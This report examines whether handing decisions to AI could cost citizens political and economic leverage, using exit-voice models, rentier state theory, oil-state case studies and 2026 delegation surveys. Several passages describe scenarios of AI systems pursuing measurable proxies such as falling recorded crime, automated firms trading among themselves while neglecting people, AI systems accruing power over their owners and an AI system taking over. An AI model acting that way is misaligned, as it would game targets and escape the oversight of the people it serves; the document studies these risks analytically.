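# Whether delegating decisions to AI costs citizens their political and economic voice

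## What gives ordinary people influence over governments and companies?

Political and economic voice is people's ability to change what governments and companies do by voting, protesting, bargaining, buying or refusing to cooperate. Some of this influence comes from law, which gives citizens a vote and lets customers shop elsewhere. Some comes from dependence, because governments and companies need ordinary people's taxes, labour and spending. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will reduce that dependence by doing the work and making the decisions that used to require people. The slow version of this worry is called gradual disempowerment. A related argument, called the intelligence curse, is that governments and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people. Whether either is right depends largely on where people's influence comes from.

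Britain's poll tax is an example of citizens having influence because their government depended on their payments. In 1989 and 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local tax on property values with a flat charge on almost every adult. Millions of people refused to pay or could not, and *Can't pay, won't pay! The Poll Tax 35 years on* (Peatfield, 2025) puts the shortfall in England and Wales at £1.2 billion in the first year. Campaigners urged people who were summonsed to turn up in their hundreds and overwhelm the courts. Thatcher resigned in November 1990, and her successor, John Major, replaced the tax. Non-payment was not the only cause, since at least 100,000 people had marched in London and Conservative MPs feared for their seats. But the government dropped the tax without first losing a general election over it, even though an estimated one million people had given up their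 vote by taking their names off the electoral roll to avoid the charge.

Kuwaitis with a grievance cannot do the same, because Kuwait has long charged no personal income tax. Its economy depends heavily on oil. Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026) reports government revenue of about 16.5 billion dinars against spending of 23.6 billion, a gap of some 23 billion US dollars, and notes that the public finances are sensitive to the price of crude. The Kuwaiti treasury is therefore short of money too, but households can do little to widen the deficit by refusing to pay tax. In this respect they lack the leverage the British refusers had, meaning the harm people can do to a government or company by withholding something it needs.

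### When withholding works

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, use a simple game between one citizen and one government to work out when a threat to withhold support succeeds. They use "voice" more narrowly than this report does, to mean protesting or lobbying, and "exit" to mean any withdrawal of support, such as emigrating, moving one's savings or voting for the other side. In the game, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. She can accept the loss, in which case the government keeps the 1 and also gets *L*, the value to it of her continued support or investment. She can exit, which is worth *E* to her and leaves the government with the 1 but without *L*. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by *c*, and see whether the government gives the 1 back.

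The solution comes from working backwards from the point where the government has ignored her protest. She will then leave only if that is better than accepting the loss, which means *E* must be above zero. If it is not, the government knows she will stay and has no reason to respond. If it is, the government must choose between keeping the 1 and keeping her, and it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning it would lose more by her leaving than it gained by taking. She must also find protest worth the trouble. When *E* is larger than 1 − *c*, she leaves without protesting, as wealthy parents do when they move a child to a private school instead of pressing the state school to improve.

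The condition on *L* matters even for people with good alternatives. An engineer may have excellent offers abroad, but a government for which her *L* is 0.5 will let her leave. *L* can also fall without anyone repealing a law or cancelling an election, so the possibility that AI could lower it deserves attention.

The model also implies that leverage is hard to measure, because a population may be quiet either when the government doesn't need its support or when the government needs it badly but knows people have nowhere else to go. Clark, Golder and Golder note that most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until 1989, when a route out opened through Hungary and the regime fell within months.

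The game treats the citizen as a single person, or a group that acts as one, which is an important simplification. One household's unpaid tax makes almost no difference to a government, so leverage comes from many people withholding at the same time, which somebody has to organise. Being unable to leave may make people more willing to organise, but the model doesn't account for this.

### Formal channels and five useful roles

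Votes, courts and consumer choice are formal channels through which people can register what they want, and votes and courts also oblige somebody to act on the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this explicit influence with the implicit influence people have because economies and states cannot run without them. It suggests that implicit influence may matter more to how states behave, and says it is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is fair, but it also means nobody has directly observed what happens when people lose this influence, so the argument has to rely on partial comparisons such as oil states.

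Consumers' influence depends on both their freedom to choose and companies' need for their money. Shoppers are free to leave a shop without buying anything, but leaving only puts pressure on the shop because it needs their money.

Governments and companies need people in five roles:

- Taxpayers fund the state. A plumber who starts asking for cash in hand costs the treasury a little, and if enough plumbers do it the finance minister will want to know why.
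- Workers make what companies sell and run what governments provide. When bus drivers strike on a Monday morning half the town is late, and the bus company has heard about it by nine.
- Customers supply companies with their income. A family that cancels a streaming subscription after a price rise is a very small part of the reason why the next rise is smaller.
- Officials turn laws into things that actually happen, and use their judgement on the way. A clerk in a benefits office decides whether a form that came a day late still counts.
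- Soldiers, and police with them, give a government its force and can decline to use it. An army that cannot fill its ranks has to offer better pay and housing, and a conscript with orders to clear a square may spot his cousin in the crowd.

Most adults fill several of these roles at once, but the leverage they get from them varies widely. A few power station engineers can do more damage by stopping work for a day than a town's hairdressers could in a month. Influence also doesn't exactly match how useful people are. Pensioners have almost no leverage as workers, but politicians court them because they vote.

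### Three changes that people run together

Arguments about AI and power often conflate labour replacement, delegation and concentrated ownership. Labour replacement means that AI does work people used to be paid for, whoever makes the decisions. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or an institution used to make. Concentrated ownership means that a few people or firms own the AI systems and collect the income from them.

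Labour replacement, delegation and concentration of ownership can each happen without the others. A town's bus company could replace its drivers with driverless buses, bought from any of a dozen makers, while its managers and the council still set routes and fares. It could delegate decisions by keeping every driver but letting an AI system set the routes and fares and pick which applicants to hire. Ownership alone could change if the drivers and managers kept their roles and used software only to forecast passenger numbers, but one firm bought every maker of that software and charged whatever it liked.

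The effects on residents and staff differ as well. Driverless buses end the drivers' power to strike. Drivers keep that power if an AI system plans the routes, but a resident who wants a stop outside the clinic may find that nobody at the company can approve it. The software monopoly costs the company money, and if the monopoly grows rich enough, it may gain influence over the council.

AI can also have more control over decisions than you would guess from who gives the final signature. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes an imagined case in which a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal power to overrule the AI but cannot afford to use it.

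### Wages, rents and government income

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. If a bakery sells £100 of bread and spends £40 on flour and electricity, it has produced £60 of income. If £36 of that goes to the bakers and £24 to the owner, the labour share is 60%. Kulveit and colleagues give about the same figure for the United States and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, though some official series have drifted down since about 2000. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and most households can spend because someone in them earns.

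Replacing workers with AI on a large scale would lower the labour share of income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still live well on income from shares, redistribution or a universal basic income, even if the labour share fell towards zero. They worry that people would nonetheless have less say in economic decisions.

Economists define rent as income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $15 to find and pump, including a normal return for the investors, and sells for $70. The other $55 is rent, which goes to whoever controls the oilfield and would still be there if they worked half as hard. A landlord's monthly rent is only partly rent in this sense, because some of it pays for the building and its repairs.

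Non-tax revenue is government income that does not come from taxing the population. In the research on this subject, it comes mostly from oil, gas and minerals. It makes sense to count taxes on an oil company's profits with this income, because ordinary people don't pay them and so can't withhold them. Political scientists call a country that relies mainly on such income a rentier state. A government that relies on income and sales taxes needs people to work and have money to spend. It also needs most of them to pay without resisting, because it could never take them all to court.

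### How much AI already does

AI agents carry out tasks that take many steps, using software much as an employee would, while older chatbots answered one question at a time. Meta, Google and OpenAI all offer AI assistants to the public, as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* noted in October 2026.

US workers have handed some work to AI, but seldom whole tasks. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, in which 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. Even in software design, where handing over a whole task is most common, only 10% of workers hand over all or nearly all of it. An earlier Epoch AI survey, conducted in spring, found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of the employed people who use it for work and created new ones for 21%.

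How much people let AI decide is harder to measure. The workers in the July survey kept 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor edits, but that figure doesn't distinguish workers who read a draft and agreed with it, and so still made the decision, from workers who sent it unread. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the AI model Claude, rated how much Claude decides on its own on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its tool for longer agent tasks, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or office conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. These are mostly small decisions about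 wording and layout, with much less at stake than deciding who gets a loan.

Companies report that they use AI agents widely but less often let them work independently. The figures in Steele (2026), *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, come from a survey of business leaders by Zapier, which sells automation software and so has an interest in the results. Only 30% of those whose organisations use agents said the agents handle most of their tasks without human intervention.

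Anthropic is probably near the far end of the range. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Yet the agents spend much of their time waiting for people. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents needing human input. For now, that makes the remaining staff more necessary, but it also gives the company a strong reason to let agents go ahead without asking. Even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

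Job losses from AI have so far been small. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect on the US labour market, where unemployment was 4.2% in June. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of respondents reporting AI-related workforce cuts over the past year was about half the share who had expected them.

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described somebody losing a job because their position was eliminated. All the companies are Anthropic customers, so the proportions will not hold for the whole economy. One company cut the number of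 reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it set an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, so it both replaced labour and delegated decisions. Neely remarks that a hiring freeze is politically easier than a round of redundancies, because it needs no announcement and leaves nobody to push back. Hiring fewer people also reduces workers' leverage over a company, because fewer of them can go on strike.

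## How could handing decisions to AI take that influence away?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any politician planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They set out the argument in January 2025, and that July a leading machine learning conference published a shorter version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025). This position paper argues for a view and reports no experiments, so readers have to judge it on its reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

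### How institutions could drift

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it. In their account, this is partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, state and culture affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. If all three drift far enough from what people want, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

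AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too, and call people's explicit and implicit influence over them explicit and implicit alignment. Much explicit alignment only works while institutions need people. A strike fails if the employer can get the same work from software, and a boycott has little effect if customers have no wages to withhold. Voting is an exception, since citizens can still vote without a job.

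The idea that AI would pursue bad rewards dates back to at least 2019, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure. He wrote that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe", as Kulveit and colleagues quote him. For example, police officers who want recorded crime to fall can already discourage a few victims from filing reports. Software with the same target, running every phone line and web form, could discourage far more of them, so recorded crime could fall even if actual crime did not.

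### Why one institution might not rescue another

If the economy stops serving people, you might expect voters to make the government fix it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this for three reasons.

Influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. Companies lobby the governments that regulate them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes to smoking.

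Protecting people from one effect of AI may reduce their influence in another way. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI companies. Households that once funded the government would then depend on it for income, which would give it leverage over them. Similarly, if the state protected people from harmful AI-made media, officials would decide what citizens may hear.

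Finally, the pressures to use AI are the same everywhere. A company, a ministry and a lonely teenager each have their own reasons for turning to it, and none of them is considering how that affects the balance of power.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when people earn less, they fund fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities, and so lose organisations that would have exposed the government's failings. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence starts with culture, because people get from it the values they use to run everything else. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a 2014 book chapter. The chapter is too early to settle whether they have, and even if they have, that wouldn't show that the loss starts with culture.

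Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and so describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. Layoffs could anger voters, which could lead to restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to win over the public and the state.

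Losses of influence can reinforce each other without growing without limit. If each unit of economic influence people lose leads to the loss of another half unit through politics and culture, then a further quarter, and so on, the total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original loss. It would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues expect a runaway loss, but they list tracking these interactions as future work, so they are guessing at the relative size of each round, which they haven't measured.

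### Why the powerful might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that what they call powerful actors, mainly states and large companies, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return on investment through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine's scenario begins when a company finds that AI can do the work of its junior office staff and stops hiring them. When profits dip, it lays off the juniors it has, and as the systems improve it does the same to managers and then to executives. In a few companies, the board eventually decides that it needs no employees at all, a stage that Drago and Laine call their most speculative. To show why companies would be tempted to replace staff, they imagine an AI system that works 20% faster and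 10% better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year. Those figures are invented, and the argument depends heavily on whether real ones come close.

Owners of capital would then need much less cooperation from other people. Today a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find and persuade talented people, and the best are often hard to recruit with money because they care more about their subject. A buyer can make as many copies of an AI that does research as they can afford, without having to offer it an interesting project. Labour is most people's main source of power, and it would no longer be worth much.

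In the last step, governments lose a financial reason for public spending. A government that gets its income from AI companies no longer earns back the cost of a school through taxes from the school's former pupils. Parents may always want human teachers, but this preference doesn't help if they have no money and those who do have no reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine compare this with states that depend on oil revenue.

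They think incentives are only part of why states now treat people better than they did a few centuries ago. They also credit the rise of liberal ideas and the growth of wealth, and they expect AI to add a great deal of wealth. This somewhat weakens their argument, because a government with less reason to fund schools might also find schools very cheap to fund, so a fairly weak motive could be enough. They reply that people would then be relying on charity.

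### Who ends up in charge?

The two accounts disagree about what happens to the rich. Drago and Laine expect society to freeze, so that whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour keeps a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to the AI systems, leaving even their owners with little real control. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. In Wilbin's highlights from an interview with him, he points out that aristocrats had land and political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

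The right remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is a small group of owners, spreading AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions, as Drago and Laine recommend, would address it directly. If the problem is that anyone who keeps people involved loses out to competitors, new owners would soon behave like the old ones. Duvenaud says he isn't worried about any particular party taking power and keeping it, because he thinks competition would force any party to disempower the population.

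Drago and Laine's version is easier to test because information about budgets and school places is public. "Drift" is vaguer, so someone already convinced of it could see it in almost any unpopular decision.

### The shared argument in five premises

Despite these differences, both accounts rest on roughly the same premises:

1. Governments and companies give ordinary people a say largely because they need them. If governments with plenty of oil money listen less than similar governments without it, that supports the premise. Duvenaud's remark that life "can only get so bad when you're needed" is too strong, though, since slave owners needed slaves, who could not withhold their work.
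2. AI will be able to do most of the work, and make most of the decisions, for which governments and companies now need people, and do it more cheaply or better. A labour share that fell steadily while the income from AI rose would be good evidence for this. It would count against it if people still found plenty of well-paid work years after AI had overtaken them at most tasks. Rising wages in the meantime tell us little, because in the economic modelling that both accounts use, wages can grow for a while and then collapse as the last tasks go.
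3. Competition will push governments and companies to use AI in this way even if they would prefer not to. To confirm it, we would need to see organisations that keep people in charge losing customers, investors or wars to those that don't. If they held their own for a decade or two, the premise would be in trouble.
4. Votes, courts and other formal channels won't preserve people's influence once nobody needs them. A democracy that drew most of its revenue from AI, and in which majorities still got their way against the AI companies, would refute this. Drago and Laine themselves treat Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, as a country that escaped the usual effects of resource wealth.
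5. People won't be able to take their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this a separate condition: dependence on AI, or handing over decisions for a time, doesn't count as permanent disempowerment unless every realistic way back has gone too. A council that scraps its AI benefits system and rehires caseworkers is evidence against the premise. A council that wants to do so and finds that nobody remembers how the job worked is evidence for it.

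The conclusion is that ordinary people would permanently lose most of their influence. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all the premises together about a 33% chance of being true. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because he also worries about AI systems seizing power suddenly.

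### How strong is the pressure to delegate?

According to this argument, good intentions wouldn't help because competition would push companies and states to delegate decisions anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers by itself. They expect the same of competition between states, especially in defence. People slow things down, as Anthropic has found with AI agents that wait for staff to answer them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in January 2026 that letting a human surgeon operate would eventually look as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

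In 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described an extreme version in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because deals close faster that way. Eventually they form a "production web" that trades mostly within itself and has no reason to look after people.

The pressure may also begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which could win on speed even if their work reflects human values less well. For example, an insurer's claims handlers might keep their jobs but use little of their own judgement, accepting nearly everything the software suggests. They could process twice as many claims as a rival's staff, but they would refuse some that they would have paid if they had read the file.

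How fast an organisation would fall behind depends on its rivals. Suppose two delivery firms each make a profit of 3% of sales. One stops having people check its schedules, saves 4% of sales and cuts its prices to match. The other must soon either cut its prices too and lose money, or keep them and lose customers. A town council or a water company with a local monopoly doesn't face this pressure. They may delegate to save money, but no competitor will replace them if they don't.

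Countries fall behind more slowly than delivery firms, unless the gap in growth is very large. If one country grows by 2% a year with people approving the important decisions, and an equally large rival grows by 4% without that approval, the rival's economy is about 21% bigger after ten years and twice as big after 36. That leaves time for public debate and several changes of government. If the rival grows by 10%, its economy is twice as big in a little over nine years. War could shorten this considerably, since an army that waits for human approval might be defeated within hours.

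Some historical evidence supports the idea that countries have to copy whatever works. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which scarce bronze gave power to a small elite in chariots, and cheaper iron later armed whole infantries and spread power more widely. This research fits the theory, but it concerns changes in weapons over very long periods, and offers little evidence about whether a rich democracy could keep its citizens involved without falling behind neighbours that did not.

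Drago and Laine also list things that would slow companies down, including regulation, unions, sceptical investors, high costs and a lack of competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) adds tacit knowledge, the know-how that staff have never written down.

Regulation could do more than slow the shift to AI, at least within one country. If the law required both delivery firms to keep their human checks, neither would be at a disadvantage to the other for having them. Parliaments can also change the laws that create some of the existing pressure. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI carries few equivalent costs. But the more a rule costs firms, the more tempted they are to dodge it. A firm may satisfy the letter of the law by having a manager approve 900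 AI decisions in a morning, too many to review properly. Foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow the rule either, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call such limits stopgaps and want international coordination.

*Position* (2026), a similarly titled paper by other researchers, proposes a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use of their models. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would narrow AI's cost advantage over people, but it would also make the treasury depend on AI, which is the situation the paper warns about. The paper also falsely states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, so its account of oil states is unreliable.

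### The argument in 2026

Duvenaud has recently put more weight on open conflict than the original paper did. He expects people without jobs to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger state income would be their only way to get ahead. He argues that governments can tolerate protest today because most people have to be at work in the morning. If 30% or 40% of the population had all day to block roads, he thinks the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse.

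Duvenaud's interviewer noticed a tension in this, because people seem to lose their power by having too much of it, and Duvenaud agreed. His version therefore includes the opposition that Jedlička found missing, but the government wins. That outcome needs a separate argument, because a government facing millions of organised citizens might give them what they want, particularly if AI has made it rich. An automated police force would affect the result more than where the taxes come from.

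Duvenaud's main reason for hope is that people would also have good AI advisers, which could warn them about what was happening and help them organise. But people can all see a problem coming and still fail to coordinate, as he says happened before the First World War. Governments might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and leave the public with versions that refuse to help plan an effective protest.

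CBS News covered this concern in October 2026, quoting a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) described it as a possibility rather than a measured outcome, and mentioned an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. Whether those employees keep their influence depends on how often they reject the AI's decisions and what happens to them when they do.

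Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually and then suddenly, as their ties to the state weaken for some years, much of the military becomes automated, and then somebody stages a coup or an AI system takes over. He is less sure what would happen without a takeover. Living costs might fall so far that most people would be comfortable for a long time, and he says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they couldn't keep collecting a small share of the income for ever.

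## Why would a government that does not need taxes listen less?

Drago and Laine's worry about governments that live on AI income comes from rentier state theory, which political scientists use to explain governments that live on oil. The theory combines work on Middle Eastern states that grew rich without taxing their people much with work on European rulers who had to ask their subjects for money and gave up some power to get it.

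### Where the theory comes from

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) traces the term "rentier state" back at least to Lenin, who used it as an insult for European governments that earned interest on foreign loans. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to any state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. He argued that such a state doesn't need to raise taxes, so it becomes less accountable to its citizens and less likely to spend the rents on developing the economy.

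In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) set four conditions for a rentier state: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people help to produce them, and the government is the main recipient. The Arab oil states met all four. Oil supplied more than 90% of their government revenue and employed no more than 3% of their workers. A country that lived on foreign tourists visiting its beaches would not qualify if most of its people worked to earn the money. Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, similarly distinguished productive states from "allocative" ones, which mainly hand out money.

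In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi assumes that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay that applies her theory to ancient Athens, says they are limited by their bargaining power and by the cost of making and enforcing deals. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* argues that rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers have to bargain with them, and so end up providing more public goods and accepting more limits on their power.

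In a 1990 book on European states, the historical sociologist Tilly argued that rulers needed so much money because they were fighting wars, and that they had to get the means from the people they controlled. Where rulers bargained with the owners of capital instead of just taking their money, states tended to become both better at war and more accountable. The political scientist Mick Moore summarises this argument in *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?* (2007).

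Moore (1998) had already brought the two lines of work together in *Death Without Taxes*, which places government income on a scale from unearned to earned. Income is more earned when the state has to work harder to collect it and when taxpayers get more real services in return. An income tax that pays for clinics is near the earned end, while oil royalties and foreign aid are near the unearned end. By then, aid made up almost half the government income of a typical low-income country. Moore argues that the more a state depends on earned income, the more likely it is to be accountable and democratic.

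### Bargaining for revenue

A king who wants money for a war can send soldiers to collect it. Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, explains that this often works badly because people resist and the collectors keep much of what they take. The king gets a more reliable income if he agrees on the tax with the people who will pay it and gives them a say in what it is used for.

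Merchants were in a good position to insist on this because they could leave. A London trader who exported Flemish cloth could move to Amsterdam or Antwerp if the English king treated him badly. Peasants couldn't take their fields with them, so landlords and tax collectors took as much from them as they could. Between 1560 and 1640, Parliament authorised only a quarter of the English crown's revenue. Between 1689 and 1714, after a civil war and the overthrow of two kings, it authorised 97%.

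If this account is right, rulers should concede power when they run short of money, and stop consulting taxpayers when they find another source. There are some good examples of rulers conceding power for this reason. Louis XVI of France needed taxes that he lacked the authority to impose, so in 1789 he summoned the Estates General, an assembly that had not met for more than 150 years, and soon lost control of it. Moore also cites Gerald Easter's comparison of Poland and Russia after communism. Poland began taxing wages directly and met resistance, but ended up with more reliable revenue and a pact between the government and organised labour. Russia bargained mainly with the people who controlled a few very large companies, and later fell back on coercion.

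A government that needs taxes doesn't always bargain for them, though. Officials in parts of rural China and Africa have collected local taxes by force or without legal authority. A government can also weaken taxpayers by dividing them. *Tax and the Governance Dividend* (Moore, 2015) describes governments that use exemptions and public spending to set groups against each other. Even Britain may have been lucky. Parliament already existed and was fairly open to successful merchants, and much of the tax revenue went on a navy, which a king could not easily use against his own people.

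### A budget of 100

Suppose a government has a budget of 100, of which 80 comes from citizens' taxes. If citizens withhold a quarter of those taxes, the government loses 20. A second government has the same budget but gets 80 from oil and 20 from taxes, so it loses 5 if its citizens withhold a quarter. The loss is the budget multiplied by tax reliance (the share of the budget that comes from non-resource taxes) and by the share of those taxes that people withhold.

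If the protesters want something that would cost either government 10, the first would save money by giving in and the second by ignoring them. To cost the second government 20, its citizens would have to stop paying tax altogether, which is much harder to organise than withholding a quarter.

This leaves out a lot. Citizens can vote out or overthrow a government that hasn't lost any revenue. Coercion can also reduce the government's losses. If the first government spends 3 on bailiffs and recovers 15 of the missing 20, it loses only 8 and no longer has a financial reason to make a concession costing 10.

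Oil income also depends on workers. If the 2% or 3% of workers who produce the oil went on strike, they could cost the second government far more than a tax strike by everyone else would. So in this example, oil shifts some leverage from taxpayers to a small group of workers, unless the government can replace them with foreigners or soldiers.

### What else the money can buy

A government with oil money can use it to keep people quiet through patronage, which means giving them jobs, contracts or cash in return for their support. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted leading families to have a stake in the new state, so his government bought land at prices that Beblawi describes as hardly related to its market value. Ordinary citizens could usually get a government job, and Beblawi says many saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.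 After a speculative stock market collapsed in 1982, the Kuwaiti government compensated "small" investors, including people owed as much as $6.75 million.

If patronage keeps oil states stable, spending on jobs and subsidies should rise when unrest threatens, and protests should grow when the money runs out. Governments that rely on taxes buy support too, but they first have to take the money from other people, who may object. In either case, the recipients have some leverage even if they pay no tax, because the ruler is buying them off to prevent trouble.

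Oil income can also pay for soldiers and secret police. Moore (2004) suggests that oil rulers have a particular reason to spend on them, because anyone who seizes the government gets the oil money too. Some rulers hire foreign mercenaries, who are less likely to lead a coup. If Moore is right, we would expect oil states to spend more on security than similar states without oil, and to use force against demands that other governments would negotiate over.

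A large army could also be a response to a rebellion that would have happened without oil. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) found that repression increased after organised movements threatened a government, whether or not the country had oil. Rulers must also be free to spend the money in these ways, and those in democratic Norway were much less free to do so.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, separate the need to bargain with taxpayers from the money available for patronage and repression. Either could change without the other. If a poor country replaced half its taxes with oil income without changing its budget, it would need taxpayers less but have no extra money for police. If it kept all its taxes and added oil income on top, it could afford more police but would still lose as much from a tax strike. Cross-country statistics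 can help show whether oil and autocracy go together, but as of 2013 Ross found no consensus on which mechanism was responsible.

### Schools, and whose money it is

Drago and Laine's point about schools also applies to oil states, because a government that doesn't depend on taxes has less to gain from educating people. Some rulers have also feared what educated people might do. Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled Oman until 1970, told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

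If these motives are strong, oil states should have worse schools than they could afford, and should improve them as they come to rely more on taxes. But it is hard to say what a country could afford. Most of the studies that Eibl and Hertog review link resource income to worse health or education, but most also adjust for national income, which oil itself raises. If a country with an income of $3,000 a head struck oil and reached $12,000, its schools might improve a lot and still look poor beside those of a country that reached $12,000 through decades of manufacturing. The few studies that adjust only for pre-oil conditions find that resources improve health and education, so the evidence that oil rulers neglect schools is weaker than it first appears.

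The last mechanism depends on what citizens want. A nurse who sees income tax deducted on her payslip every month may feel that the government is spending her money and take an interest in where it goes. Beblawi thinks people who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". To them the budget is mostly a list of things they will receive. If he is right, a new tax should make people follow public spending more closely, even if nothing else about the government changes. Researchers can test this with experiments. Moore wrote in 2004 that nobody knew how strong the effect was, though he cited a report of it in Indonesia after the government broadened its tax base in 1984.

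But people can feel that oil money belongs to them even if they pay no tax. In 1966, opposition groups from Oman and Bahrain issued a charter that called for the people to "benefit from its own material resources". They were angry partly because they saw the Sultan hoard growing oil wealth while living standards rose in neighbouring countries.

### Buying people off or neglecting them

The theory's supporters disagree about how oil rulers will treat the public. Writers in Beblawi's tradition expect generous welfare, because it keeps people quiet and the rulers can afford it. Others, who build formal models of rulers' incentives, expect rulers to keep the money, because they gain little from a healthy and educated population and may have reason to fear it.

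Eibl and Hertog show that both happen. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 a head, and the same autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. Yet their children's chances of survival were very different:

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
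| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Child mortality fell by 94% in Oman and by 59% in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which started from a worse position and had no large oil income until the 1990s. But in 2010, after well over a decade of oil wealth, its child mortality was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where most countries had far less money.

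Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers provide welfare when they fear losing power to a mass movement. Otherwise, they expect rulers to enrich themselves and a small circle. The threat has to come from people who want to take over the central government, because a new clinic is more likely to win over people who want a better government than people who want a separate country.

This idea was developed from British diplomatic records on Oman. Oil income alone did little for Omanis. In 1968 Sultan Said allocated 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. A rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to free the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north. The Sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed him that July with British support. Qaboos and the British both believed development was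 needed to prevent a revolution.

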